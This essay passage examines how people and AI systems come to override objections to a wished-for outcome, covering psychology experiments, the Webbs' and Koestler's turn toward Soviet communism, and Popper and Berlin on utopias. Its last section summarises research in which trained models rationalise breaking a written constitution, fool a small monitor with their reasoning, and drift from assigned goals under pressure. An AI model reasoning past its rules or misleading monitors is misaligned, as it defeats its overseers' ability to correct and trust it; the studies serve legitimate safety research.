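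The prospective users of day care had started out believing that home care was better, yet they were more impressed by the evidence for day care. Distrust of surprising results, which can be reasonable, doesn't explain this, because it would have made them more sceptical of studies that favoured day care. Because the researchers chose people whose plans conflicted with their beliefs, they could separate the effect of wanting a conclusion from the effect of already holding it, which isn't possible in most experiments on biased judgement.

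The readers' beliefs also changed after both groups read the same mixture of evidence. Those who planned to use day care moved an average of 2.8 points, from 7.72 to 4.89, close to the scale's midpoint, which meant that the two kinds of care were equally good. Those who planned to use home care moved an average of only 0.7 points, from 7.89 to 7.17 (p < .001 for the difference between the two changes).

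This looks like people overriding an objection while believing they have answered it. Each of them could have cited a study that favoured day care and given a reason for trusting its method. But if they had all answered the objection, their opinion of a method would not have depended so heavily on whether its result suited their plan. The comparison between groups can't show which individuals overrode their objection. For example, someone who had always thought randomised studies more reliable, and happened to read that the randomised study favoured day care, had a good reason to reconsider.

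This result also calls for caution because each group had only 18 people, so a few unusual ones could have affected it considerably. Bastardi and colleagues didn't assign anyone a plan, and people who intend to use day care may differ in other ways from those who don't. For example, they might have held their belief in home care less firmly or been readier to defer to research.

The way the researchers selected participants could also have exaggerated the change. People who plan to use day care generally think fairly well of it, so some of those who answered the survey with a 7 or 8 may have been unusually doubtful that day and would have given a lower number the second time whatever they had read. This effect, known as regression to the mean, would probably be stronger among prospective users of day care than among the others. It seems unlikely to account for a drop of almost three points,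 but the study had no group that answered twice and read nothing, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

### Whether wanting something makes people expect it

Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93 per cent of Roosevelt's supporters and 73 per cent of Hoover's predicted that their own candidate would win. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, cite these figures as an example of how closely people's hopes and predictions agree. But they point out that the hopes may not have caused the predictions. The same news might have made someone both like Roosevelt and expect him to win, and some voters may have come to support the candidate they thought was winning.

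Krizan and Windschitl reviewed experiments on the desirability bias, in which wanting something to happen makes a person think it more likely. To isolate the bias, they included only experiments in which researchers varied how desirable an outcome was and participants had no real control over it. Most of these used games of chance. In a 1951 experiment, children drew a card from a pack in which they knew one card in ten was a picture card. Almost half expected to draw a picture card if it would win them a point, but none did if it would lose them one. Two years later, another researcher tried similar games on undergraduates, using packs with various proportions of marked cards. In that experiment, 61 per cent expected a marked card when it would win points, and 48 per cent expected one when it would lose them.

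Krizan and Windschitl combined 12 such experiments, with 841 adult participants, and found that the odds of predicting an outcome were about 2.3 times as high when people wanted it. For example, if half the participants predicted a card when they didn't want it, about 69 per cent would predict it when they did. Stressing accuracy, or offering money for it, made no significant difference.

In other experiments, participants stated how likely the outcome was or how confident they were. Across nine samples, with 286 people, wanting the outcome made practically no difference to their answers, with an average effect of 0.01 standard deviations. In about half of the samples, people were slightly less optimistic about outcomes they wanted. In five samples from more natural settings, the average effect was 0.20 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions.

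Guesses and stated probabilities may differ because a guess can be arbitrary. If half of the cards in a pack are picture cards, neither guess is better, so people may name the card they hope for without believing it is more likely. The bias in guesses seemed greatest when the odds were moderate, although the differences between packs were not statistically clear. If someone asks the woman whether her father will be well next summer, she may give a hopeful yes, but she might give a more sober answer if asked for a percentage.

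This makes it harder to argue that attachment works mainly by making people too optimistic. Yet the prospective parents changed their beliefs a great deal after one short session. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that expectations might be harder to bias than other judgements because people who predict a card know they will soon turn it over, and they may not want to be wrong or disappointed. Somebody who decides that day care is as good as home care will never see how the same child would have turned out at home. Large plans are more like the day care decision, because nobody will check the prediction soon and the planner can usually blame a bad result on something else.

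The review also leaves out futures that people can help to bring about, which matter most for attachment. Krizan and Windschitl excluded them because a person with some control over an outcome can reasonably expect their own determination to make it more likely. If the woman wants the farmhouse enough to mend the boiler and drive to her father's every weekend, she may be right to expect the move to go well. An experimenter who studied such cases would need to separate justified confidence from overconfidence, which is much harder than counting the picture cards in a deck.

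### Whether acting or choosing changes what people like

The woman could also become attached through what she does. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger published in 1957, people feel discomfort when their thoughts or actions are inconsistent, which motivates them to remove the inconsistency. If she pays a deposit on the house while still minding how far it is from her father, she can relieve the discomfort by minding less. The commitment would then directly weaken her objection, and for decades psychologists thought they had good evidence that this happens.

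Much of that evidence came from experiments on induced compliance, in which people argue for something they oppose. The theory predicts that they will come to agree with it more if they feel they chose to argue for it, since people who were only following instructions have an excuse. In a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, 30 students who opposed a ban on alcohol on campus wrote essays about it. Those who wrote in favour of the ban and felt free to refuse changed their attitudes more than the other two groups. The effect was 2.4 standard deviations, which is very large for social psychology, but each group had only ten students.

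Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment with some improvements to the method and a much larger sample of 4,898 students, recruited in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In most places, the students wrote about raising tuition fees and believed that a university committee would read their arguments. One group had to argue for higher fees, and another argued for them after the experimenter reminded them that the choice was entirely theirs. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the committee to look into.

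Students who received the reminder felt much freer to decline, but it made no difference to their opinion of higher fees. On a scale from 1 to 9, where 9 meant strong agreement with the increase, those who had felt free to refuse averaged 2.60 afterwards and those who had simply followed instructions averaged 2.66. Vaidis and colleagues had designed the experiment to be very likely to detect an effect as small as 0.2 standard deviations, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

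But students who had freely written in favour of higher fees were more favourable to them than students who had written about other topics. One explanation is that thinking up arguments for something makes people like it better, whether or not they chose to argue for it. Another is that arguing against one's own opinion causes dissonance even without a choice, and Vaidis and colleagues note that students in the low-choice group may have felt some dissonance. Either way, the woman might warm to the farmhouse by listing its advantages for a friend. The replication gives her much less reason to fear that freely choosing to do something will by itself make her agree with it.

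Experiments on free choice bear more directly on attachment, because they involve options that people want. Typically, participants rate some objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate them again. Afterwards they tend to rate the chosen object higher and the rejected one lower. In 2010 Chen and Risen pointed out that this could happen even if nobody's preferences changed, because ratings are imprecise. Someone who gives two posters six points each may like one slightly more. They will probably choose that one, and they may also rate it higher the second time.

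A small calculation shows how large this illusion can be. Suppose that, among pairs of posters a person rates equally, the true difference in how much they like the two is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. If they always choose the poster they truly like more, it will be better by about 0.8 points on average. When they rate the posters again, the average gap will therefore have widened from zero to about 0.8 points, even though their tastes have not changed. To correct for this, researchers can compare people who choose between the two ratings with people who rate the posters twice before choosing. If the gap widens more in the first group, that is evidence that choosing had an effect.

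*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that had corrected for the problem, with 2,191 participants in total. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), which is between small and medium by the usual conventions, and there was no evidence of publication bias. This result is much better evidence than any of the earlier uncorrected studies because it excludes the obvious alternative explanation, that choices merely reflect preferences people already had.

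Choosing something may not make people prefer it in every kind of decision. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large online experiment on decisions under risk, with a preregistered design and analysis. The researchers found no support for the idea that choice alone has this effect. People may find it harder to reinterpret a gamble with stated odds and prizes than a picture or a holiday, whose appeal depends partly on interpretation. If so, an imagined future should be even easier to reinterpret, but nobody in these experiments was choosing one.

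Carmon and colleagues found what seems to be the opposite effect. Their participants found a rejected option more attractive immediately after the choice. They explained that people who had closely considered both options felt the loss of the one they gave up. They made no prediction about the option people chose, so its appeal could have risen as well. After turning down the farmhouse, the woman might regret it that evening and later persuade herself that the house was damp. The experiments don't establish whether the first reaction usually gives way to the second.

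Still, the meta-analysis suggests how small decisions could add up. If the woman puts the farmhouse at the top of her list, then picks it for a second visit, then chooses it over a cottage nearer her father, each choice may make her like it a little more, which would make the next choice easier. But these effects may not accumulate, since each could fade before the next choice, or her liking could reach a limit after one or two choices.

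### Whether people come to care less

The people who planned to use day care probably changed their belief about it because they still cared how their children would turn out. If they had stopped caring, they would have had no need to think better of day care. Similarly, the woman has a motive to tell herself that her father is recovering only while his illness troubles her. Such biased beliefs are therefore a poor sign of value drift, and may even be evidence that the person still holds the original value.

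The experiments on choice come closer to measuring what people want, but liking one object more than another is very different from caring about a parent. The woman could like the farmhouse more with every visit and still mind her father's loneliness as much as before. She would then be more likely to move only because the house appealed to her more. A researcher would have to measure separately whether she had come to care less about him, and none of these experiments did anything similar. Students' opinions about fees don't settle the question either, because someone can change their mind about fees by coming to believe that the money would improve teaching.

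Most of the measurements also came soon after the imagining, reading or writing. Kappes and Oettingen had people choose what to read straight after a daydream, and Vaidis and colleagues asked students for their opinions as soon as they finished their essays. The people who subscribed to cable television are an exception, but subscribing once is a weak test of lasting change. A prospective parent could have decided in the laboratory that day care was just as good, then returned to her old opinion within days. Testing Armstrong's claim that lost values seldom return would require measuring the same people again months or years later.

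## Testimony from people who set aside objections to a political ideal

The English social researcher Beatrice Webb kept a diary from 1873 until her death in 1943, according to the LSE Digital Library. During those years she and her husband Sidney went from denouncing the Soviet Union to admiring it, so readers of her diary can follow the same people's objections for decades, which none of the experiments allowed.

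### The Webbs before they saw Russia

The Webbs were leading members of the Fabian Society, which hoped to bring in socialism so gradually that few people would notice. They thought revolution was useless and immoral. In 1915 Beatrice wrote that revolutionary violence had the same nature as war, since both expressed a desire to impose one's will on others.

Liebman's *Fabianisme et communisme* uses the diary, letters and books of Sidney and Beatrice Webb to trace their views of Russia. In 1918 Sidney supported Allied military intervention against the Bolsheviks, partly because their peace with Germany had weakened the Allies. Over the next few years the Webbs described the Soviet state as a tyranny, bureaucratic state capitalism, and a dictatorship the workers had to endure. Beatrice compared it to Italian fascism, and as late as 1927 she publicly called the revolution the greatest misfortune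 in the history of the labour movement.

By then she was also losing faith in the alternative. From 1925 she complained in her diary that the leaders of the Labour Party lived too comfortably to represent the poor, and by February 1931 she doubted that gradual change would ever produce socialism. In mid-1930 she began to read everything she could find about Russia, favourable or hostile. That June she wrote that its rulers seemed more sincere than British and American ones, and more devoted to the public good. The Webbs made friends with the Soviet ambassador and his wife, and in July 1931 Beatrice wrote that the embassy was the only place where she felt at ease. In September she wrote that she and Sidney were without doubt on Russia's side.

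In January 1932, Beatrice Webb admitted that she and her husband Sidney would go to Russia with a bias in its favour. They sailed that May. In November 1935 they published *Soviet Communism: A New Civilisation?*, a book of about 1,200 pages, and later dropped the question mark from the title. They described a planned economy without unemployment, led by a disinterested elite and no longer driven mainly by profit. They thought that within twenty or thirty years the Soviet Union would probably be the world's richest country and the one whose people had the most individual freedom.

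### What became of the Webbs' objections

| What they had objected to | What they wrote in 1935 or later | What became of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Workers running industry themselves | The Soviet government had given up workers' control. | They answered it, since the policy had changed. |
| Dictatorship over the workers | The Communist Party could act on ordinary citizens only by persuasion, and Stalin was not a dictator. | They withdrew it, on weak grounds. |
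| Bureaucracy | People made this charge because they were impatient with the administration that any industrial society needs. | They blamed the critics. |
| The violence of revolution | Terror was unavoidable in a revolution and a civil war. | They kept it but gave it less weight. |
| Dogmatism | It was a childhood illness that would pass once the danger of war and counter-revolution had gone. | They kept it but expected the problem to solve itself. |

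The Webbs had argued since the 1890s that workers should not manage industry, so the Soviet government met their objection by any standard when it gave up its experiment with workers' control. But this cannot explain when they changed their minds, because the government gave up the experiment barely a year after the revolution and the Webbs remained hostile for almost another decade.

The Webbs' treatment of dictatorship looks much more like overriding an objection. They argued that the Soviet constitution gave nobody a dictator's powers, that Stalin said he carried out the instructions of the party's Central Committee, and that he was not vain enough to think himself infallible. They also suggested that "democracy" and "oligarchy" were outdated categories, while still calling the Soviet Union a democracy. In 1923 they had looked past the phrase "dictatorship of the proletariat" and asked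 who held power. It is hard to believe that at that time they would have accepted a written constitution and Stalin's own word as an answer.

Sidney and Beatrice Webb acknowledged that the deportation of the kulaks, the better-off peasants, had caused more human misery than anyone could calculate, although they explained the policy more readily than they condemned it. *Wish-dreams of the Webbs* (Welch, 1985), a hostile review of Beatrice's later diaries, quotes doubts that she kept private. She felt "uneasiness" and "deep distrust" about Soviet Russia, and considered their book on the country an "illegitimate venture" as research because she and Sidney had neither the equipment nor the opportunities for it. In one entry she called reports of famine and purges "horribly distracting".

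Beatrice found these reports distracting, which suggests she still minded whether people starved. She seems to have kept the value and turned her attention away from the evidence, though a few phrases chosen by an unfriendly reviewer are weak support for this reading. Liebman reports that when Soviet policy in the years around 1939 worried the couple, they refused to say so publicly. Beatrice joked that old people sometimes fall in love in the most ridiculous way, with their chauffeurs for instance, and that she and Sidney thought it more dignified to have fallen in love with the Soviet Union.

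### Koestler in Ukraine

The Hungarian-born journalist Arthur Koestler joined the German Communist Party at the end of 1931. The next year he began a long tour of the Soviet Union sponsored by the Comintern, the international organisation of communist parties. He had committed himself to the Soviet future before he saw the evidence against it. He explained how he had dealt with that evidence in *The God That Failed*, a 1949 collection of essays by writers who had turned away from communism.

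From his train, Arthur Koestler saw starving families begging at Ukrainian stations. A passage from his 1954 autobiography, reproduced in Understanding Society's *The Holodomor* (2021), describes peasants at every station holding out icons and linen. He accepted what people told him, that the beggars were kulaks who had resisted the collective farms. When a maid fainted from hunger in his hotel room in Kharkov, he also accepted the manager's explanation that her ration card had been delayed. He wrote that he had learned to attribute whatever shocked him to Russia's past and to treat whatever he liked as a sign of its future.

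If he followed this rule consistently, nothing he saw could count against the Soviet system. Hunger at one station should have made him slightly less confident in collective farming, and hunger at every station should have made him much less confident. But if he would have blamed the past for hunger whether or not the farms were failing, seeing it at more stations could not change his view of them.

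Koestler had presumably always thought it wrong to let people starve. Unlike the Webbs, who dropped a political objection they had held for years, he kept this value but came to see the beggars as enemies who had brought hunger on themselves. An objection suppressed in this way can return once the explanation fails, and Koestler's did. Understanding Society's *Koestler's observations of Soviet totalitarianism* (2022) attributes his lifelong rejection of Soviet communism to what he saw on the tour. If so, the effect was slow, because he did not leave the party until 1938.

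He wrote the essay more than ten years after he left the party. By then he knew what the famine had been, and he may have made his younger self's reasoning sound more mechanical than it was. A former believer also has a motive to say he deceived himself, since otherwise readers might think he had understood the famine and not cared. Beatrice Webb's diary is better evidence because she wrote each entry without knowing how events would turn out.

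### Russell's visit in 1920

The philosopher Bertrand Russell went to Russia twelve years before the Webbs and also wanted the future that its rulers promised. In *The Practice and Theory of Bolshevism*, Russell (1920) wrote, "I went to Russia a Communist." But in an earlier book, *Roads to Freedom*, he had already worried that Marxism would give the state too much power.

Russell was in Soviet Russia from 11 May to 16 June 1920 with a British labour delegation. The government gave the visitors a luxury train, a cavalry guard, military parades and banquets, until they felt "like the Prince of Wales". They wanted to see how people lived, and Russell describes a friendly game of hide and seek in which the hosts praised the next banquet and the guests asked for a quiet walk. He talked to people in the streets and on village greens through neutral interpreters, and the delegation met members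 of the opposition parties with no Bolsheviks present. He spent an hour with Lenin, then travelled down the Volga and talked to peasants and schoolmasters.

He concluded that British sympathisers mistook the dictatorship of the proletariat for a new kind of representative government, when the Bolsheviks meant "dictatorship" literally and used "proletariat" to mean the Communist Party. He found sincere communists who worked sixteen hours a day, spared themselves as little as anybody else, and crushed opposition without mercy. Meeting people who had no doubts greatly increased his own, particularly about holding any creed so firmly that one would inflict widespread misery for it. He finished the book in September and published it in November.

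Russell kept both the ideal and his objections. He still believed communism was necessary, and said that if he were Russian he would support the government, because the likely alternatives were worse. But he would not accept the end of free inquiry in exchange for a fairer economy. He also thought the West could reach socialism by less painful methods. Beatrice Webb had lost that hope by the time she turned to Russia, which may have made it harder for her to admit what was wrong there.

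### Other explanations for the change of mind

World Socialist Movement's *The Silliness of Bernard Shaw and the Webbs* suggests that the Webbs were won over by their Soviet hosts' flattery. This is unlikely to be the main cause of their support, since Beatrice had declared herself on Russia's side eight months before they sailed, but the tour could have strengthened it. Welch complains that the Webbs knew no Russian, had no independent interpreter and relied on official documents and show places. But Russell's hosts also put on a show for him, and he looked for people who weren't part of it.

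False information must have made admiration easier, since Soviet officials concealed the famine and some foreign reporters helped them. But the Webbs also had access to unfavourable accounts. In November 1932 a visitor warned, in The Spectator's *Russia As I Saw It*, that only the boldest Russians would test where criticism became treason, and that workers could not elect their representatives by direct and secret ballot. Beatrice's nephew by marriage, the journalist Malcolm Muggeridge, also drew attention to the famine. A reader could have doubted any one of these reports in good faith, because accounts of Russia conflicted. The Webbs' confidence about Soviet democracy is harder to defend, since their own book included evidence that the party's leaders met in secret and had stopped holding regular congresses.

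Fear of fascism came too late to start the Webbs' change of mind. Hitler took power in January 1933, and Liebman thinks that fascism mattered less to them before their book appeared than it did afterwards. Fear of fascism much better explains why they stood by the Soviet Union later in the 1930s. Loyalty to friends and allies can explain why they kept doubts out of print, but it explains less about what Beatrice wrote in private. Koestler's loyalty is harder to separate from his attachment to the future he wanted, because he belonged to the party that promised it. Russell thought group loyalty was common, and accused other Western socialists of suppressing the harsher features of what they had seen. Lee writes in his review, *The Practice and Theory of Bolshevism, by Bertrand Russell*, that many of the socialists and trade unionists who visited Russia came home as supporters, or pretended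 to be.

The best rival explanation is that argument and events persuaded the Webbs. Liebman describes their change of view as a discovery as much as a conversion. They had wanted a planned economy since the 1890s, trusted experts and distrusted crowds, and he thinks the disorder of the revolution had repelled them more than the lack of political liberty. Stalin's first Five-Year Plan began in 1928, a year after Beatrice's last public denunciation, and capitalism then fell into a worldwide slump. When Sidney returned to Russia in 1934, he kept murmuring happily that it worked. In *Marriage for Socialism*, Barnard (1979) recounts that Beatrice told an embarrassed audience in Moscow in 1932 that she and Sidney sympathised with Soviet communism precisely because they were not orthodox Marxists.

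This explains very well why they came to admire Soviet planning, but not why they stopped calling the country a dictatorship, since a dictatorship can have a plan. They could have written that Russia was a dictatorship and that they now thought the benefits justified it. Their denial is some evidence of attachment, and it resembles the laboratory finding that people judge evidence more favorably when it suits their plans.

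The order of events can rule out a cause that came too late, but it can't show which of the earlier causes was responsible. Beatrice's despair about Labour, her friendship with the ambassador, her liking for planning and her attachment to Russia all grew within a few years, and she could hardly have separated their effects herself. These cases also can't show how often attachment overrides objections. Historians remember the Webbs because their change of mind was surprising, and publishers wanted former communists who could describe a dramatic break. Someone who admired the Soviet Union in 1930, read about the famine in 1933 and quietly lost interest would probably have left no memoir.

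### How a perfect end can justify any cost

Russell and the Webbs disagreed partly about how much present suffering a better society could justify. The philosopher Karl Popper addressed this question in *Utopia and Violence*, a lecture he gave in Brussels in June 1947. He begins with an argument he finds both attractive and dangerous. The argument is that an action is rational if it serves some end, so rational politics seems to require people to settle on the ideal society before working out how to reach it.

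He argues that this leads to violence. Science can't determine which ultimate ends to choose, and argument can't always do so, so people with different ideals come to resemble followers of rival religions. Those in charge must win the others over or crush them. Building the ideal society also takes a long time, and people's aims are likely to change along the way. The steps already taken might then have led away from the new aim. The planners therefore have a reason to use propaganda and suppress criticism, so that everybody keeps wanting what the planners wanted at the start.

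The Webbs are a difficulty for this argument because they worked for a socialist society for some forty years by writing reports and inviting politicians to dinner. People who disagree about an ideal can also vote, compromise or test it on a small scale. Popper has shown why planners who insist on one final aim and have the power to impose it might turn to violence, but not that everyone with a distant ideal will do so.

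In his 1988 essay *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin warned that if people really could make humanity just, happy and harmonious for ever, no sacrifice would seem too great. To use invented figures, a revolution that killed a million people but created a society that saved 10,000 lives a year would make up for the deaths after a century. With only a 1 per cent chance of success, the expected gain would take 10,000 years to match the loss, but a perfect society that lasted for ever would still justify the revolution, so doubt about success is not enough to defeat the argument.

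Berlin denied that such a society was possible. Liberty and equality, for example, are both real goods, but people can't have as much of both as they might want. He also thought no solution would last. In a passage that Philosophy Break quotes, he says that children who obtain what their parents longed for will face new problems, "brought about by the very solutions of the old ones". If the new society in the example lasted only fifty years, it would save at most 500,000 lives, half as many as were lost in the revolution.

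This removes the unlimited prize but leaves open whether a limited one could justify terrible harm. Popper rules that out, saying that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations" and that nobody should ever balance one person's misery against another's happiness. Taken literally, the second rule would forbid a railway that delighted a whole city and made one householder miserable. A weaker rule against sacrificing lives for a distant ideal would allow the railway and still forbid the revolution.

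Someone who accepts such a sacrifice may always have believed that a good enough future could justify mass killing. They would then be applying a principle they already held, however bad, rather than overriding an objection. But the Webbs had believed the opposite, at least about revolutions, before they became attached to the one in Russia.

### In defence of imagining a better society

Popper wanted people to keep reforming society, and recommended fighting concrete evils such as poverty, disease and illiteracy, which people can see and can agree about more easily than an ideal. He also accepted that people had realised ideals once declared impossible, including institutions that keep the peace within a state without tyranny.

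A defender of utopian thinking could reply that people often need to imagine a better society before they see that they can remove an evil. In 1897 the Webbs pictured a country in which every capable citizen had enough food, education and leisure to pursue knowledge and beauty. Without such a picture, a reformer might have seen a factory worker's ignorance as a fact of life. Russell also gave the Bolsheviks credit for spreading hope, and believed that communism would probably never succeed anywhere without a heroic first attempt. Even Berlin worried that his own alternative, a politics of compromise, was too dull. In a later text that Schneiderman (2014) quotes, he admits that it "does not engage the generous emotions" of the young.

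The Marxist philosopher Maurice Cornforth also rejected Popper's picture of his movement. *The Open Philosophy and the Open Society* (Cornforth, 1968) treats Marxism as a scientific outlook that develops and tests policies, which would make it quite unlike a fixed blueprint. This is a good reply if the people in charge will accept that a policy has failed. But by the time Koestler reached Ukraine, officials were blaming the hunger on the peasants, and he accepted their explanation.

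## Tests and records of AI systems

Long after he saw the famine, Koestler wrote down how he had explained it away, and he may have tidied his reasoning. Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can read it straight away. Researchers can also put the same question to a system hundreds of times with one detail changed. Some have used this to test whether a system will find reasons to break a rule in its instructions. Others have studied how AI systems affect the judgement of the people who talk to them. This is closer to Armstrong's siren world, where the AI's aims stay fixed and any change happens in the person.

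Suppose a company trains an AI system by rewarding it for every farmhouse it sells. The training makes the system recommend farmhouses more often, whatever it writes about them. When a buyer mentions that her father is ill, the system may write that country air will do him good. This justification may have had no influence on the recommendation. It also does not show that the system has come to care less about sick fathers, since it may never have cared about them. To show a change in values, researchers would need to compare how the system treated reasons such as a father's illness before and after training, and find a difference in many situations, including some that do not involve selling houses.

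### Reasoning past a written rule

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained five copies of a small language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to have particular habits and then told them to do the opposite. One copy learned to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for help robbing a bank. The other four learned to favour one side of a choice, either between a gamble and a safe option or between a reward now and a larger one later. For each training question, the model reasoned and answered 16 times, and the training pushed it towards the highest-scoring answer and away from the lowest. Within ten rounds, the copies were usually earning the maximum score.

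Howe and Carroll then tested each copy on about 60 new questions. This time its instructions included a list of principles, which they call a constitution, that favoured the opposite behaviour. The copies followed these principles less and less as training went on, although they kept discussing them in their reasoning. In one case the model chose an immediate payoff, although under the constitution it should have chosen the option with the greatest long-term benefit. It misread a principle about helpfulness to suit this choice, and played down a principle about creating value by remarking that it "may not even need it in a year". In another piece of reasoning, the model defended writing a racist essay on the grounds that angering people would raise awareness and so help to combat racism.

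Of the two copies that dealt with gambles, one had learned caution and the other had learned to take risks. Each was given principles favouring the other's habit, and each gave reasons for keeping its own. Those reasons evidently depended on the training and not on the merits of caution. Similarly, the prospective parents who planned to use day care rated more highly whichever research method had supported it.

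The experiment tests what happens when a system with a strong existing pull towards an option encounters a reason against it. The copies acquired their habits before they encountered the principles, so the experiment does not show a system losing an objection it already had. The copy that learned to comply with harmful requests comes a little closer to showing this. Before training, the model refused to explain how to rob a bank, and after four rounds it gave step-by-step instructions. But it lost that refusal because of the rewards, not because it pictured a successful robbery.

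The written reasons may not have affected the choices much either, since Howe and Carroll believe the model could have answered these questions without writing any reasoning. They also distinguish unfaithful reasoning, which does not reflect how the system reached its answer, from motivated reasoning, which is shaped to support a conclusion fixed in advance. Written reasoning could be both faithful and motivated, so checking whether it is faithful would not reveal the bias.

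Part of the effect could come from the wording of the test. In the four tasks about choices, the instructions first asked the model what it thought the right answer was and only then told it to work through the principles. This is like asking the woman which house she wants before asking about her father. Howe and Carroll also tried simply telling the model to follow the principles rigorously. It followed them more often on average, but in most of the tasks it still followed them less as training went on.

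The researchers next tested whether another AI system would notice the motivated reasoning. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and its scores rose as training progressed. One of the researchers scored 50 of the same examples and agreed with the model exactly on 27 and to within one point on 46. A small monitor did much worse. This monitor, an unmodified copy of the original Llama model, was used to judge whether an answer respected the constitution. In a growing number of cases, it correctly reported a violation when it saw only the final answer but approved the same answer when it also saw the reasoning. The larger model made this mistake in no more than 2 of 60 cases.

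Companies often use small monitors because they are fast and cost less to run. They could send doubtful cases to a larger monitor, but if the small one classifies the excuse as acceptable, it has no basis for marking the case as doubtful. People may face the same difficulty. A friend who knew only that the woman had once thought four hours too far and had now signed a contract might see the problem sooner than one who had heard her explanation.

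Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one small model, and rewarded it throughout for the behaviour that the constitution later forbade. No developer would do that on purpose. They don't know whether a training set with a few bad examples would have a similar effect.

### Whether writing an essay changes a chatbot's opinion

The woman might also warm to the farmhouse by arguing for it. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tried a version of the induced-compliance experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first of two studies, the model wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution in statistics. After each essay, the researchers told it that they were moving on to an unrelated task and asked it to rate Putin on four scales, using its broad knowledge and not the essay. Even so, the favourable essays raised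 its ratings by about one standard deviation compared with the statistics essays, and the hostile essays lowered them by about as much.

The second study, with 900 essays, varied how much choice the instructions appeared to offer. Half of the time, they required a certain kind of essay. The rest of the time, they let GPT-4o choose freely but added that one kind would be more useful. Compared with the essays on statistics, a favourable essay raised the ratings by 0.95 standard deviations without apparent choice and 1.24 with it. A hostile essay lowered them by 0.81 without apparent choice and 1.09 with it. Apparent choice made the shift about a third larger, but most of the shift occurred even without it.

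Lehr and colleagues had expected choice to make no difference to a machine. To check whether GPT-4o had simply written better essays when it seemed to have a choice, they had another model rate 600 of them. Differences in quality didn't explain the result. They concluded that GPT-4o shows something that functions like a human self, but left open how closely the process resembles human attitude change.

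Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) rejected this reading in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. A language model produces each word from the preceding text, and the essay and the sentence about free choice are both part of that text. Cummins and colleagues add that apparently irrelevant features of a prompt can change a model's answers in extreme and unintuitive ways, and that this doesn't require anything like a self. Lehr and colleagues responded in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had described GPT-4o as mimicking human dissonance and had clearly stated that their results do not indicate sentience. They also offered new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence.

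The critics have the stronger argument about selfhood, because a difference of a third between two wordings is weak evidence of a self. The finding also seems odd because GPT-4o fit the textbook account of dissonance better than the students in the large replication, for whom apparent choice made no difference. The model may have learned that account from its training data. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which tests language models on classic psychology experiments, warns that moving an experiment to an invented setting stops a model from reciting the original, but the model can still reproduce the general pattern the experiment is supposed to show. The paper does not examine GPT-4o's essays on Putin, so this explanation is only a guess.

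Writing about something doesn't shift every system's answers. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) used language models to simulate people in several classic experiments. Agents built to follow a theory of attitude change, such as Festinger's, changed their attitudes, but a minimal agent without such a theory didn't in any of the experiments. Models also don't accept everything they read. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) presented four models with conflicting evidence about 12 health claims, varying the quality of the evidence and the authority of its source. Some models shifted much more easily than others, but none shifted much on clearly false claims.

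The essay experiment bears on whether committing to something in writing makes one judge it more favourably. Lehr and colleagues didn't ask about a future or record an objection. They compared separate conversations and didn't measure the model's opinion before and after an essay within the same one. The model doesn't change, so a new conversation without the essay starts where the old one did, which is very unlike losing a value that seldom returns.

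### Agents that drift from a goal

The longer a task runs, the more time an agent has to drift from its assigned goal. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but did not order it to switch. The researchers measured drift as the fall in the proportion of the budget invested in line with the assigned goal. An agent that invested 80 per cent of its money this way without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure would score 0.2.

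With simple instructions, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Calling the goal the agent's "one and only" goal reduced drift considerably in every case. The most effective emails appealed to something else that developers train models to do, such as being helpful. For example, a message about what pension funds needed worked better than a blunt demand for profits. An agent that found a good reason to compromise can get the same score as one that gave way to pressure, so the score doesn't show whether an agent answered an objection or overrode it.

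A second experiment more closely resembles attachment. The researchers told the agent to pursue profits for a while as a means of cutting emissions later, then checked whether it returned to its original goal. They were looking for early signs of "intrinsification", in which a system comes to treat a means as an end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal almost perfectly, even after 64 simulated quarters of pursuing profits. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Agents were generally worse at selling shares they already held than at choosing new ones. When Arike and colleagues added pressure and asked each agent at the end what its goal was, GPT-4o mini gave the wrong goal in a large majority of runs.

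Repetition seems to explain this better than the agent coming to love money. Arike and colleagues replaced the agents' earlier replies with meaningless strings of characters. The more of these strings an agent had in its record, the worse it followed its instructions afterwards. A single filler message of the same total length had much less effect. The agents seem to have continued whatever pattern their record contained, though most of the correlations behind this conclusion weren't statistically significant. Similarly, a woman who drives to the farmhouse every Sunday out of habit may or may not also want the house.

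Newer models resist the same pressure well. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested several models from 2025 and found practically no drift over 30 quarters when the goal was profit. But when these models took over a fund from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several of them continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Some of the others correctly identified the goal and put new money into the right shares but didn't sell the old ones, although they had been instructed to use the whole budget. Their stated goal was right but their behaviour was wrong, with no need for an excuse, which is the reverse of what Howe and Carroll saw.

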